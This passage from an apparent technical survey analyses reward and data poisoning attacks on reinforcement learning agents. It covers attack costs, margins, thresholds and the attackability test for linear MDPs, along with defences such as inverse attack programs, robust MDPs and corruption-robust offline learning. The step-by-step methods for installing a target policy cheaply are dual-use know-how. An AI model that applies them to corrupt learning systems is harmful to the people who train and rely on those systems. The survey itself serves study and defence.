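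The attack targets rare sequences of behaviour because, as in the example with two altered records out of 202, false records do the most damage where few honest ones remain to outweigh them. Zhou and colleagues support this with an upper bound on the learner's error that grows exponentially with the length of a poorly covered sequence, but an upper bound doesn't show that large errors must occur. The experiments are better evidence, since attacks on rare sequences did more damage than attacks on randomly chosen or high-value ones.

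The damage also depends on the learning algorithm. Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, attacked four algorithms on a simulated walking robot. At their most damaging setting, CQL's return fell 82%, from 3,718 to 681, and IQL's fell 33%, from 1,779 to 1,197. IQL started with a much lower return than CQL but ended with the highest of the four. Random changes at the same setting reduced CQL's return by only 15%.

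Qiu and colleagues also found that, in 27 of 28 settings, concentrating the attack budget on the most influential records did more damage than giving every targeted record the same limit. A defender who assumes that edits are spread evenly will therefore underestimate the damage a given total change can do.

Neither study calculates an action gap or a score margin, so their results can't confirm that a wider margin protects a neural network. They do set a low upper bound on how much data an attacker must corrupt to cause these losses.

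### Several learners trained on one dataset

When several agents learn from the same data, the attacker must ensure that none of them has an incentive to depart from the target. *Reward Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the smallest change to the recorded rewards that achieves this. The target policies need not be an equilibrium of the original game. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (2023) considers two players with opposed interests. Under mild conditions, an attacker can make them adopt any chosen pair of policies as a false Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by deviating alone. According to the paper, results for a single agent don't carry over directly.

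Attacking two opposing learners can require payoff changes twice as large, in the maximum norm, as attacking a single learner with two equally good actions. In a one-round example, the row player receives whatever the column player pays, all payoffs start at zero, and the attacker wants both players to prefer their first action by a margin of m. The payoff for the target pair must then be at least m above what the row player would get by deviating, and at least m below what the column player would pay by deviating. The two deviation payoffs must therefore be at least 2m apart, so one of them has to change by at least m. With a single learner, the attacker could raise the target's reward by m/2 and lower the alternative's by m/2. Here, raising the target's payoff makes it more attractive to the row player but less attractive to the column player.

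## Learners still in training: what the margin buys and which environments resist

A learner that is still in training receives its rewards one step at a time, so the attacker has to keep altering them until the learner settles on the target policy, and perhaps afterwards. The attack cost is the sum of these changes, and it is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of steps. When rewards have no limits, an attack with sublinear cost exists for every target policy, and a margin only increases its cost. Limits on the rewards, or on how the learner generalizes from them, can rule out such an attack.

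### How many steps the attacker has to alter

Rakhsha and colleagues propose an attack that reuses the offline solution. The attacker first computes an altered MDP in which the target policy is the only optimal one, by a score margin of ε. At each step, the attacker then draws the reward and the next state from this altered MDP instead of the real one. The learner treats this as an ordinary environment, and any competent learner ends up following the target policy, though it tries other actions first.

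The learner's regret limits how often this happens. For a learner that maximizes average reward, regret after T steps is ρT minus the rewards it has collected, where ρ is the best possible average reward. Here, all these quantities refer to the altered MDP. Let V and Q be the target policy's values in that MDP, with ρ subtracted from the reward at every step. Then the loss from taking action a in state s is

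V(s) − Q(s,a) = V(s) − R̂(s,a) + ρ − Σ_s′ P̂(s′|s,a) V(s′).

Add this up over T steps. The value of each next state cancels, on average, against the value of the state where the following step begins. What remains is the regret plus the difference between the first and last state values, which is at most 2 max|V|. Every step on which the learner follows the target adds zero to the sum, and every deviation adds at least the action gap g. Therefore:

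expected deviations ≤ (expected regret + 2 max|V|) / g.

A score margin of ε guarantees an action gap of at least ε/μ_max, where μ_max is the largest share of time that any neighbour spends in the state where it deviates. Substituting this for g gives the theorem of Rakhsha and colleagues:

expected deviations ≤ μ_max · (expected regret + 2 max|V|) / ε.

If the attacker alters feedback only when the learner deviates, the total attack cost is at most the number of deviations times the largest change at any one step. Many standard learners have regret that grows roughly with √T, and the attack cost then grows no faster.

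The margin in this formula is the one the attacker imposes. A wider margin requires a larger change at each altered step but leaves fewer steps to alter. In the two-state example, suppose the learner maximizes average reward and the attacker's target policy is "always move". The attacker reports a reward of −g for every stay, a change of 1 + g, and leaves the rewards for moving at zero. All the target's state values are then zero, so the number of deviations equals the regret divided by g.

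Suppose also that the learner's regret is at most 20√T when rewards span a range of 1 or less, and proportionally more when they span a wider range. After a million steps, the guarantees are:

| Imposed gap g | Change per deviation | Most deviations | Highest total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 200,000 | 220,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 3 | 20,000 | 60,000 |

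Although a narrow gap keeps the attack cost low offline, it makes the cost highest here because the learner takes a long time to tell the two actions apart. Beyond g = 1, the wider range of rewards cancels the benefit of a larger gap, while the cost per deviation keeps rising. At g = 1, the average attack cost per step is at most 0.04 after a million steps and 0.004 after a hundred million.

For discounted rewards, Rakhsha and colleagues replace regret with a bound on the number of steps on which the learner takes an action that no near-optimal policy would take. If "near-optimal" means within ε of the best score, only the target policy's actions qualify, so the bound directly limits how often the learner deviates from the target.

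### Why the target's own rewards have to stay the same

The offline attack with the lowest cost can be a poor choice against a learner in training. To install "always move" with a gap of 1, the lowest-cost offline attack in the maximum norm lowers the rewards for staying by 1 and raises the rewards for moving by 1. Once the learner has settled on moving, every step brings a false reward and adds 1 to the attack cost, so the total is close to a million after a million steps. The attack in the table changes individual rewards by twice as much, but its total cost is at most 40,000 because it adds no cost when the learner moves.

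Attacks that change only non-target actions are mainly useful against learners still in training, whereas offline, leaving the target actions alone looked like just a restriction. Rakhsha and colleagues compared this kind of attack with one on all actions in their four-state chain and nine-state navigation task, using a margin of 0.1 and 20 runs of each. Both attacks used the same altered-MDP method and no knowledge of the learner's algorithm. The non-target-only attack made the learner follow the target policy at low cost, while the total cost of the attack on all actions grew in proportion to time.

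The attacker's cost also depends on how the learner explores. In these experiments, the average cost kept falling against UCRL, which explores less as it becomes more certain. Against Q-learning with a constant exploration rate of 0.001, the average cost levelled off, as did the learner's average number of deviations. If such a learner chooses evenly between two actions whenever it explores, it deviates on 0.05% of steps forever, and the attacker has to respond each time.

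### What the original margin buys

The original policy's margin affects these bounds only through the size of the change at each deviation. If staying earned 3 instead of 1, the attacker would have to lower it by 3 + g instead of 1 + g. At g = 1, this doubles the bound from 40,000 to 80,000, but it still grows with √T. Widening the margin therefore raises the attack cost by some factor, but the average cost still shrinks to zero as T grows.

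Hiding the model from the attacker doesn't change this either. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* describes an attacker who starts out knowing neither the rewards nor the transitions. The learner trains for T episodes of H steps each, and the attacker estimates upper and lower bounds on each average reward from what it observes. Whenever the learner deviates from the target policy, the attacker reports a reward so low that even the best possible continuation after deviating looks worse than the worst possible continuation after obeying. The attacker therefore never has to learn the transitions. Against learners whose regret grows with √T, the total attack cost also grows with √T, up to logarithmic factors.

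All this assumes that the attacker can report any reward, however low. A defender who can limit how low reported rewards go is much better off.

### Limits on the change at each step

The thresholds of Zhang and colleagues, mentioned earlier, apply to an attacker who can change the reward at every step by at most η. The victim uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated action values. After each step, the victim moves the entry for the action it took towards the reward plus γ times the best value in the next state. The attacker sees the whole table and can choose each change accordingly. The attack cost is the number of steps on which the table does not yet favour the target policy, so tampering forever adds nothing to it.

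Even this attacker can't push the table arbitrarily far. Under the usual conditions on the learning rate, every entry eventually stays within η/(1 − γ) of its true optimal value, whatever the attacker does. This gives two thresholds below which the attack fails. If g is the action gap of the truly optimal policy, the learner settles on that policy whenever η is below

η₁ = (1 − γ)g/2.

To install a particular target, the attacker needs η to be at least

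η₂ = (1 − γ)/2 × (the target's largest shortfall in action value),

where the shortfall at a state is the optimal action's value minus the target action's. In the other direction, a fixed change to the rewards is enough to install the target if η is above

η₃ = (1 + γ)/2 × (the same largest shortfall).

The first threshold is the quick guarantee (1 − γ)g/2 from the offline case, so it holds even against an attacker who adapts to the learner. Here the margin keeps the learner safe instead of only making an attack harder.

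Zhang and colleagues calculated the thresholds for a chain of five states in which every move gives a reward of -0.1 and the right-hand end gives a reward of 1. The target policy is to walk left into the wall from the leftmost state. The table compares the chain with the two-state example, where the target policy is "always move".

| Threshold | Meaning | Two-state example | Five-state chain |
|---|---|---|---|
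| η₁ | Below it, the learner keeps the optimal policy | 0.05 | 0.0069 |
| η₂ | Below it, no attack installs the target | 0.05 | 0.0069 |
| η₃ | Above it, a fixed attack installs the target | 0.95 | 0.132 |

In both cases the upper threshold is 19 times the lower one, and the outcome between them is undecided. Solving the offline program narrows this range. In the two-state example, any change of more than 0.5 per entry makes "always move" the only optimal policy, and Q-learning converges to it, so only changes between 0.05 and 0.5 remain undecided.

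An attack that can eventually install a target policy may still be slow. In the chain, a fixed attack with η = 0.2 needed an average of about 9,430 of 100,000 steps, over 1,000 trials, to make the learner's table match the target and keep it matched. An adaptive attack with η = 1 needed about 30. The fixed attack is slow because it has to wait for random exploration to reach distant states, which can take exponentially long in the number of states. The adaptive attack uses temporary rewards to lead the learner to the most distant target state first, sets the action there, and then works back towards the start. If the attacker targets only a few states, the time this takes grows polynomially.

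Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should give good actions a large lead over bad ones. This helps only if the limit on the attacker's changes stays fixed. Multiplying every reward by 10 also multiplies η₁ by 10, but it gains nothing if the attacker can then make changes ten times as large.

### Rewards confined to a range

A learner that knows genuine rewards lie between 0 and 1 can reject anything else. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* proves that this is sometimes enough to stop an attacker who must leave the target policy's rewards unchanged. The proof uses the earlier two-step example, in which the target policy always stays, earning 0.25 per step in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2. Staying twice in state 1 earns 0.5, while switching to state 2 and then staying earns 0.6 even if the switch earns nothing.

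Overriding the learner's actions without changing the rewards fails in the same example. If the learner chooses to switch in state 1 and the attacker makes it stay instead, the learner earns 0.25, the same as if it had chosen to stay. The attacker can therefore at best make the two choices equally good.

An attacker who can change both actions and rewards always succeeds if the target's actions have positive average rewards. Whenever the learner deviates, the attacker substitutes the target's action and reports a reward of zero. The learner then reaches the same next state as if it had obeyed, but earns nothing. The imposed gap is the smallest average reward among the target's actions, 0.25 in the example, and the total cost again grows with √T. The paper also shows that no attack whose cost grows more slowly works against every learner of this kind.

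The impossibility result assumes that the attacker wants a sublinear cost. Suppose runs start in either state with equal probability, and the attacker adds slightly more than 0.1 to the reward for staying in state 1 at the second step. Staying twice then earns slightly more than 0.6, and the target becomes optimal once the attacker also reports zero reward for switching. The attack costs about 0.1 in every run that starts in state 1, or 0.05 per run on average, which is about 6% of the target's average return of 0.85. The total cost grows linearly with the number of runs, but a determined attacker might well be able to sustain it.

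### A test for linear MDPs

These results cover particular limits and examples. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a test that determines, for a given environment and target policy, whether an attack with sublinear cost exists. It applies to linear MDPs, in which each state-action pair has a list of d numerical features φ(s,a), and rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of these features. The reward at step h is φ(s,a)·θ_h, so one parameter list θ_h determines every reward at that step. A tabular MDP, which has a separate entry for each pair, is the special case with one feature per pair.

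The attacker looks for altered parameters θ†_h that give the target the widest possible lead:

maximize ε
subject to Q†(s,π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s,a) + ε for every other action a,
φ(s,π†(s))·θ†_h = φ(s,π†(s))·θ_h,
‖θ†_h‖ ≤ √d.

The first two conditions apply only to states that the target policy visits at step h. Q† is the action value under the altered rewards, so ε is an action gap. The second condition keeps the target's own rewards unchanged, and the third keeps the altered rewards from becoming too large. The program is convex, and standard solvers can find its maximum, ε*. The environment is attackable at sublinear cost if and only if ε* is positive. Otherwise, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call it intrinsically robust.

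Shared features can protect a learner even when no limit on individual rewards constrains the attacker. Suppose each run lasts one step and starts in X or Y. The only action in Y earns 0.8. In X, the target action earns 0.4 and an alternative earns 0.6. The features are (1, 0) for the target action in X, (0, 1) for the action in Y, and (0.5, 0.5) for the alternative. The two target rewards fix the parameters at (0.4, 0.8), so the alternative must earn 0.6, and ε* is −0.2. The attacker can't make the alternative look worse without also changing the learner's reward estimate for a target action.

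The two-step example with rewards between 0 and 1 also fits into the test. The pairs don't share features there, so the attacker can set each switching reward separately, and zero is the best choice for all of them. The target's lead over switching is then:

| State | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10 | 0.25 − 0 = 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.20 − 0.25 = 0.95 | 0.60 − 0 = 0.60 |

The smallest lead is −0.1, which is the value of ε* that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues report for this example.

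Two details of the calculation can reverse the answer, the first being the limit on rewards. The gap is −0.1 only if the altered rewards must stay between 0 and 1. With four features, the norm condition alone allows a parameter vector with a norm of up to 2, so the attacker could make the rewards for switching negative and achieve a gap of about 1.7.

The second is the start distribution. If every run starts in state 1, the target never visits state 2, so the attacker can freely falsify the rewards there. Reporting zero for all of them makes switching worthless, and ε* rises to 0.25. If the defender starts a few training runs in state 2, the attacker has to report the true rewards there.

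Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also say that their test reproduces the threshold η₃, with ε* = 2(η − η₃)/(1 + γ). This formula gives the gap that the fixed attack of Zhang and colleagues creates, but a better attack may exist. For "always move" with η = 0.6, the formula gives −0.37, whereas an attacker who raises the rewards for moving by 0.6 and lowers those for staying by 0.6 creates a gap of 0.2. Both attacks also change the target's own rewards, which the test forbids.

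### Why the sign of ε* decides the matter

Suppose first that ε* is positive. The attacker solves the program and reports the reward φ(s,a)·θ†_h whenever the learner deviates from the target or reaches a state that the target never visits. When the learner follows the target, the true and altered rewards are the same, so the attacker does nothing. The learner therefore sees an environment fully described by the altered parameters, in which every run with a deviation loses at least ε* on average. The number of such runs is at most the regret divided by ε*, as in the theorem of Rakhsha and colleagues. No reward changes by more than 1 + √d, so the attack cost is sublinear if the learner's regret is sublinear.

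The other direction is harder to prove because it has to rule out every possible attack. An environment counts as attackable only if an attack exists against every learner with sublinear regret, so a single such learner that resists all attacks shows that the environment is not attackable. The proof uses LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm for linear MDPs. It estimates action values by regression on the features, adds a bonus to actions it is unsure about, and picks the action with the highest total. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues protect it against tampering only by strengthening its regularization, the penalty that keeps the estimates small. This raises its regret to about T^(3/4).

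Suppose ε* is negative, yet some sublinear-cost attack makes this learner follow the target in almost all of T runs.

1. The learner visits every state-action pair on the target's path a number of times proportional to T.
2. The attacker's changes add up to much less than T. Spread over that many visits, their effect on the regression shrinks to zero. Working backwards from the last step, the learner's values for the target's own actions approach the true ones.
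3. Since the learner keeps choosing the target's actions, their estimated values plus bonuses must be at least as high as those of the alternatives. The bonuses on the target's actions shrink to zero, and no bonus is negative. In the limit, the target is at least tied for best at every state it visits.
4. The learner's estimates therefore correspond to reward parameters that keep the target's rewards unchanged and give it a lead of at least zero. Such parameters would satisfy the program with ε ≥ 0, although its maximum is negative. This is a contradiction, so no such attack exists.

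The X and Y example illustrates the second step. An attacker could ignore the linear form and report zero every time the learner tries the alternative in X. With n honest records of each target action and m false records of the alternative, plain least squares lowers both parameters by 0.6m/(2n + m). The estimates for the alternative and the target action in X both fall by that amount, so the alternative keeps its lead of 0.2 however many false reports the attacker makes.

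If ε* is zero, the attacker can achieve at most a tie, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues classify the environment as robust.

Another attack doesn't require knowledge of the environment. For roughly the first √T runs, the attacker alters rewards to steer the learner onto the target policy, while recording the true rewards to estimate how strongly it must penalize each deviation. It then applies those penalties and barely changes the rewards for following the target policy. The total attack cost grows roughly as T^(3/4), faster than the √T of the attack with unlimited rewards. The guarantee holds only if the learner follows a certain kind of optimistic algorithm and sees enough variety in the data. The environment may still be vulnerable if the attacker's calculation finds no workable penalties.

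### Tests on simulated tasks

Real tasks are rarely linear MDPs, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used CTRL, which trains neural networks to find features that make a task approximately linear. They applied it to three standard control problems. The attacker aimed to make Half-Cheetah, a two-dimensional running robot, run backwards, to make the car in MountainCar climb the hill on the wrong side, and to make Pendulum hold its rod at 90 degrees instead of upright. They also included FrozenLake, a small grid world in which the attack succeeds if the learner doesn't reach the goal.

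For each task they collected 100 representations that the test labelled vulnerable and 100 that it labelled robust, and attacked the learner for up to 20,000 runs. They judged the outcome in two ways. One was whether the total reward change levelled off, compared with a straight line fitted to the early part of training. The other was whether the learner ended up doing what the attacker wanted. The table shows how often the outcome matched the label.

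| Task | Vulnerable: cost levelled off | Vulnerable: learner adopted target behaviour | Robust: cost did not level off | Robust: learner did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |

The results for the vulnerable label are convincing, because a working attack proves that the environment is vulnerable. The results for the robust label are weaker evidence, because the attack in these trials came from the same program that had failed to find a positive gap, and another method might have done better. Even this attack produced the target behaviour in 7% to 12% of the cases labelled robust.

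### What a "robust" label covers

Half-Cheetah, a simulated robot, received both labels. CTRL finds different features each time it runs, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues stopped some runs early to collect enough representations of each kind. Each label therefore applies to one learned representation of Half-Cheetah, and they make no guarantee for the underlying task. A defender who tests one representation finds out little about a learner trained on another.

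The X and Y example shows the same thing without neural networks. It is robust for a learner that uses the shared features. In the same environment, with the same true rewards, a learner that keeps a separate average for each action would estimate from the false reports that the alternative is worth nothing, and would choose the target.

Small errors in the features can also change the label. In an experiment with randomly generated linear MDPs, noise in the features often reversed the sign of ε*, even at low levels, while noise in the transition probabilities never did. Noise in the reward parameters mattered mainly when ε* was close to zero. At the highest noise level tested, the sign stayed the same in at least 98% of cases where ε* was more than 0.1 from zero, but in only 60% of cases where it was closer. A defender should therefore report the value of ε* as well as its sign.

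Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also claim robustness only against the reward changes that the program allows, which use a single fixed set of altered parameters, are linear in the features, and leave the target's rewards exactly as they were. When ε* is zero, their proof relies directly on this restriction.

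## Planning when the rewards or data may have been altered

An ordinary planner adopts whatever policy the attacker has made optimal. A more careful planner can limit the damage, but only if the defender assumes something about the attack. If the attacker could have made any change, the true rewards could be anything, and no policy's performance can be guaranteed. The strongest assumption is that the attacker changed only what was necessary to make the chosen policy optimal. Weaker assumptions limit how much each reward or probability could have changed, or how many records the attacker could have altered.

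### If the attacker made the smallest possible change

Banihashem and colleagues designed a defence that solves the reward-attack program in reverse. The defender knows the transition probabilities and sees the altered rewards R̂, but not the true rewards R. The defender assumes that the attacker made the target policy π† optimal by a score margin of ε, using the smallest L2 change to the rewards. The defender can easily identify π† because it is the only optimal policy under R̂. The rest of the defence takes three steps.

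1. Under R̂, compute how far each neighbour of π† trails behind it, and keep the neighbours that trail by exactly ε. A neighbour that trails by more did not constrain the attacker, so it reveals nothing about the change.
2. Work out which true rewards are possible. The cheapest L2 attack adds nonnegative multiples of occupancy differences to the true rewards, one for each neighbour kept in step 1. Undoing it gives R = R̂ + Σ_i α_i (d^i − d^π†), where d^i is the occupancy of neighbour i and every α_i is at least zero. The defender doesn't know these weights, so the candidates form a cone that starts at R̂ and extends without limit.
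3. Find the policy with the best worst-case score over the cone. A policy's score under a candidate R is its score under R̂ plus Σ_i α_i (d^i − d^π†) · d^π. If one of these dot products is negative, a large weight makes the score arbitrarily low. If none is, the worst case is that all the weights are zero.

The defender therefore solves

maximize d · R̂
subject to (d^i − d^π†) · d ≥ 0 for every neighbour i kept in step 1,

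where d must also satisfy the balance equations. This is a linear program. In each state, the resulting policy takes each action in proportion to its share in d, so it may randomize. Its true score is at least its score under the altered rewards, which the defender can calculate.

In the two-state example, the attacker who imposes an action gap of 1 leaves rewards of 0 for staying and 1 for moving. "Always move" then scores 1, and both its neighbours trail by 0.95. With the rewards ordered as stay in A, move from A, stay in B, move from B, the two constraints are

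0.95 d(A,stay) − 0.5 d(A,move) − 0.45 d(B,move) ≥ 0,
0.95 d(B,stay) − 0.45 d(A,move) − 0.5 d(B,move) ≥ 0.

Adding them shows that the learner must stay at least as often as it moves. Only moving earns anything under the altered rewards, so the best solution is to stay or move with equal probability in each state. This policy scores 0.5 under both the altered and the true rewards. Under the true rewards, "always move" scores 0 and "always stay" scores 1. The defender can't safely choose "always stay" because the observed rewards might be genuine, in which case staying earns nothing.

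When actions don't affect transitions, the defence always chooses with equal probability among the target's action and the actions tied for second place at the required distance. Banihashem and colleagues give an example with one state and seven actions. The true reward is 10 for the best action and 3 for the attacker's choice. The defence mixes three actions for an average of about 7.3, which reduces the loss from 7 to about 2.7.

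On the four-state chain, with an attack margin of 0.1, the defence policy differs from the target in only one state, where it goes left 94% of the time instead of always going right.

| Policy | Score under true rewards | Score under altered rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Original optimal policy | 0.34 | −0.03 |
| Attacker's target | −0.42 | 0.11 |
| Defence | 0.03 | 0.03 |

(The paper's caption swaps the target's two scores. These come from its table.) The calculation took 1.83 seconds for a chain of 100 states.

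### Is the defence better than obeying the attacker?

A guaranteed score doesn't answer this, because the target might happen to do even better under the true rewards. In the 2021 preprint, Banihashem and colleagues give a condition for comparing the two. For every neighbour kept in step 1, the defence policy π_D must satisfy

(d^i − d^π†) · d^π_D ≥ (d^i − d^π†) · d^π†.

If this fails for one neighbour, some candidate in the cone gives that neighbour a weight so large that the defence loses to the target by any amount you like. If it holds for all of them, the defence's loss is at most

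max{ Δ̂, ζ/(1+ζ) · (target's loss + ε) + Δ̂ − ε },

where Δ̂ is the target's lead over the defence under the altered rewards and ζ depends only on occupancies. In the two-state example, Δ̂ is 0.5 and ζ is about 1.85, so the defence loses at most 0.82. It actually loses 0.5, and the target loses 1.

The condition always holds when switching one action barely changes how often the learner visits each state. If actions have no effect on transitions, the factor ζ/(1+ζ) is at most one half. The preprint's simple test for this compares the largest change in the share of time spent in any state with the square of the smallest share. The two-state example fails that test badly, at 0.45 against 0.0025, even though the condition holds, so the condition is worth checking directly.

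### Guessing the margin wrong

The defender rarely knows the attacker's margin, ε. In Banihashem and colleagues' method, the defender chooses an upper limit, ε_D, and compares it with the smallest lead of the apparent optimal policy over any neighbour. If that lead is within the limit, the defender takes it as ε. If it is larger, the defender assumes that nobody has tampered and keeps the policy.

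Setting the limit too high does no harm if there was an attack, since the smallest lead then equals the true ε, but it can lower the score substantially if there was none. Under the genuine two-state rewards, "always stay" leads both neighbours by 0.05, so a defender with a limit of 0.05 or more suspects an attack and solves the linear program. The solution is again to toss a coin, which halves the defender's score even though there was no attack.

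A defender who sets the limit too low adopts the target policy and gets no protection. An attacker who knows the limit can exploit this by raising the score margin, which may add little to the L2 cost. For "always move", raising the margin from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the L2 cost from 1.21 to 1.32. Banihashem and colleagues leave the interaction between the attacker's margin and the defender's limit as an open problem.

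Noise also causes problems because it destroys the exact ties used in step 1. In experiments on a navigation task and a grid world, random noise hurt the defence more when added after the attack than before it, though the defence still beat the undefended learner. Raising the tolerance for treating gaps as equal from 0.0001 to 0.1 helped when rewards were noisy. Without noise, the higher tolerance could lower the score because the defence then included neighbours that had not constrained the attack.

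### If the attacker was wasteful

An attack can change the rewards more than necessary without reducing the defence's true score. For example, an attacker could install "always move" by lowering both rewards for staying by 2 and leaving the rewards for moving alone. The L2 cost is 2.83, compared with a minimum of 2, but both neighbouring policies still trail by 0.95. The defence still chooses between staying and moving with equal probability and gets a true score of 0.5, although the score it can guarantee falls to −0.5.

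A much smaller amount of unnecessary change can break the guarantee. If an attacker lowers the reward for staying in B by 0.1 more than the minimum-cost attack does, the neighbour that stays in B trails by 1.045, so step 1 drops it. The linear program then protects only against changes in A, and its solution always moves from B and stays in A about half the time. This solution appears to score 0.67 but actually scores 0.33. An attacker could do this deliberately by leaving one unimportant neighbour at the margin and pushing the others beyond it.

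A weaker guarantee holds even if the attack was otherwise inefficient, as long as the attacker didn't raise the reward for any action outside the target policy. A policy that takes only such actions then has a true score at least as high as its altered score. An attacker who minimizes an Lp cost with finite p never raises those rewards, because doing so only makes deviating from the target policy more attractive. In the last example, "always stay" has an altered score of −0.05 and a true score of 1.

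Under the maximum norm, an attacker can raise other rewards without increasing the attack cost, as long as no change exceeds the largest one the attack already needs. Banihashem and colleagues prove that, under this norm, no guarantee is possible for some altered rewards. They also show that the best defence is easy to compute when the defender knows that the cost is an L1 or L2 norm, but NP-hard to compute when the defender knows only that it is an Lp norm with finite p.

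### If every change has a limit

A defender may make no assumption about the attacker's motives and suppose only that the true model lies within some distance of the observed one. A robust MDP represents this with an uncertainty set, which contains the possible rewards and transitions. The planner looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return over this set. *Robust Dynamic Programming* (Iyengar, 2005) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) developed this approach for uncertain transitions.

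The calculation is value iteration with one extra step:

V(s) = max over π_s, min over (R̃,P̃) in the set, of Σ_a π_s(a) [R̃(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P̃(s′|s,a) V(s′)].

Before choosing an action in a state, the planner finds the allowed rewards and transition probabilities that give each action its lowest value. For instance, if the transition probabilities for each state and action may change by at most β in the L1 norm, the worst change moves up to β/2 of probability from the next states with the highest values to the one with the lowest.

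Solving one state at a time works only if the set is rectangular, which means that the worst case in one state doesn't restrict the worst case in another. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, note that the problem can be NP-hard without this condition. A separate limit on each entry gives a rectangular set. A total budget for the whole model, like the L1 and L2 attack costs, does not, because changes in A leave less of the budget for B. A defender can make the set rectangular by assuming that the attacker can use the full budget in every state, but the resulting plan is more pessimistic.

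### Reward uncertainty as regularization

Derman and colleagues proved that planning against uncertain rewards is equivalent to planning with the observed rewards and a penalty on the policy. Learning algorithms often use such penalties, called regularization, to keep a policy from becoming too extreme. In each state s, the penalty is the most that an allowed reward change can lower the policy's expected reward. If the change has norm at most r, the penalty is r times the dual norm of π_s, where π_s(a) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. This follows from the same duality between norms as the robustness radius.

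The form of the limit makes a surprising difference:

- If each reward may change by up to r, the penalty is r times the sum of the action probabilities, which is always r. Every policy's worst-case score falls by the same amount, so the robust planner picks the same policy as an ordinary one.
- If the changes in a state may add up to at most r, the penalty is r times the largest action probability. A learner that always takes the same action exposes itself to the full r, while a learner that tosses a coin exposes itself to only half.

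In the earlier two-state example, the altered rewards are 0 for staying and 1 for moving. The attacker changed each reward by 1, a total of 2 per state. A defender who allows for a change of up to 1 in each reward chooses "always move", which has a worst-case score of 1 − 1 = 0 and a true score of 0. A defender who allows for a total change of up to 2 per state tosses a coin to choose between staying and moving. This has a worst-case score of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 but a true score of 0.5. The second defender's guarantee is lower because its set of possible models contains every model in the first defender's set.

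The coin is the better choice whenever the total limit per state exceeds 1. This holds even when the rewards are genuine, in which case the coin halves the score, so robust planning has to give up some score for protection whether or not anyone has tampered.

Derman and colleagues also showed that policy iteration converges as fast with uncertain rewards as with known ones. An ordinary penalty on the policy covers only uncertainty in the rewards. If the transitions are uncertain as well, the penalty must also depend on the value function, which is why the method is called "twice regularized". According to the extended version, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), the link between robustness and regularization was already well established in statistical learning, and applying it to reinforcement learning could yield methods that need less computation and still have robustness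 guarantees.

### A good worst case is different from a wide margin

A margin compares two policies in the same model, while worst-case planning evaluates each policy in the model that is worst for it, which can differ between policies.

With the genuine two-state rewards and a limit of 0.1 on each entry, "always stay" has the best worst-case score, 0.9. Its robustness radius is only 0.05, so an attacker within the limit can make another policy optimal. This doesn't matter for robust planning, because "always stay" is still guaranteed 90% of its original score.

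Transitions behave in the same way. In the modified example, where staying in B earns 2, the original optimal policy moves from A to B and then stays. Changing some rows by just over 4/9 is enough to make "always stay" optimal instead. But a robust planner that allows for changes of β to every row keeps moving from A until β exceeds 8/9. At that point the worst model cuts the value of being in B to 12, and moving from A is worth

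0.9 × (5/9 × 12 + 4/9 × 10) = 10,

the same as staying. The attacker needs only half as much because the attack can help the rival policy while it hurts the original one. A worst-case planner never considers changes that help a policy.

The policy with the best worst case may not be optimal in the observed model. Suppose one action has a trusted reward of 0.6 and another has a recorded reward of 1 that could be wrong by up to 0.5. The robust choice is the first action, because its worst case is 0.6 rather than 0.5, even though its recorded reward is 0.4 lower. Planning for the worst case therefore suits someone who wants to avoid a disastrous return, but someone who wants a particular approved policy to remain optimal should compute its radius.

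### If only some records changed

An attacker who contributes part of a dataset can make extreme changes to a few records. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) assume that the attacker sees all the data and replaces a fraction c of the records with anything. They study linear MDPs with d features and runs of H steps, and measure the loss in total return.

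No algorithm can guarantee a loss smaller than the order of dHc, even if the learner chooses how to collect the data. In the tabular case, d is the number of state-action pairs, |S||A|, so some pair accounts for at most 1/d of the records. An attacker who concentrates all the corruption on that pair can control a fraction dc of its records and shift its average reward by about dc. The learner can't tell whether the pair is really that good, so any decision it makes is wrong in one of the two cases.

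With 20 states and 5 actions, altering 0.1% of the data can corrupt 10% of the records for the rarest state-action pair, and altering 1% can corrupt all of them. The damage can grow with the number of pairs because the learner has to estimate a separate average for each one, and the attacker can target the pair with the fewest records. In ordinary supervised learning, robust methods can keep the damage from growing with the number of features.

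Zhang and colleagues also give algorithms that come close to this limit. They plan backwards from the last step, using regression methods that tolerate outliers. How well this works depends on coverage:

- If the data cover every direction in feature space, the loss is at most of order H³c/ξ, plus a term that vanishes as the data grow. Here ξ measures how well the data cover the worst-covered direction. It is at most 1/d, so the bound is at best H³dc, which matches the lower limit except for the power of H. The algorithm doesn't need to know c.
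- If the data cover only some policies, the algorithm subtracts a penalty from the value of poorly covered actions. Its loss relative to any covered policy grows with √c instead of c. For c = 0.01, that is 0.1 instead of 0.01. The algorithm also needs to know c, or a close upper limit on it.

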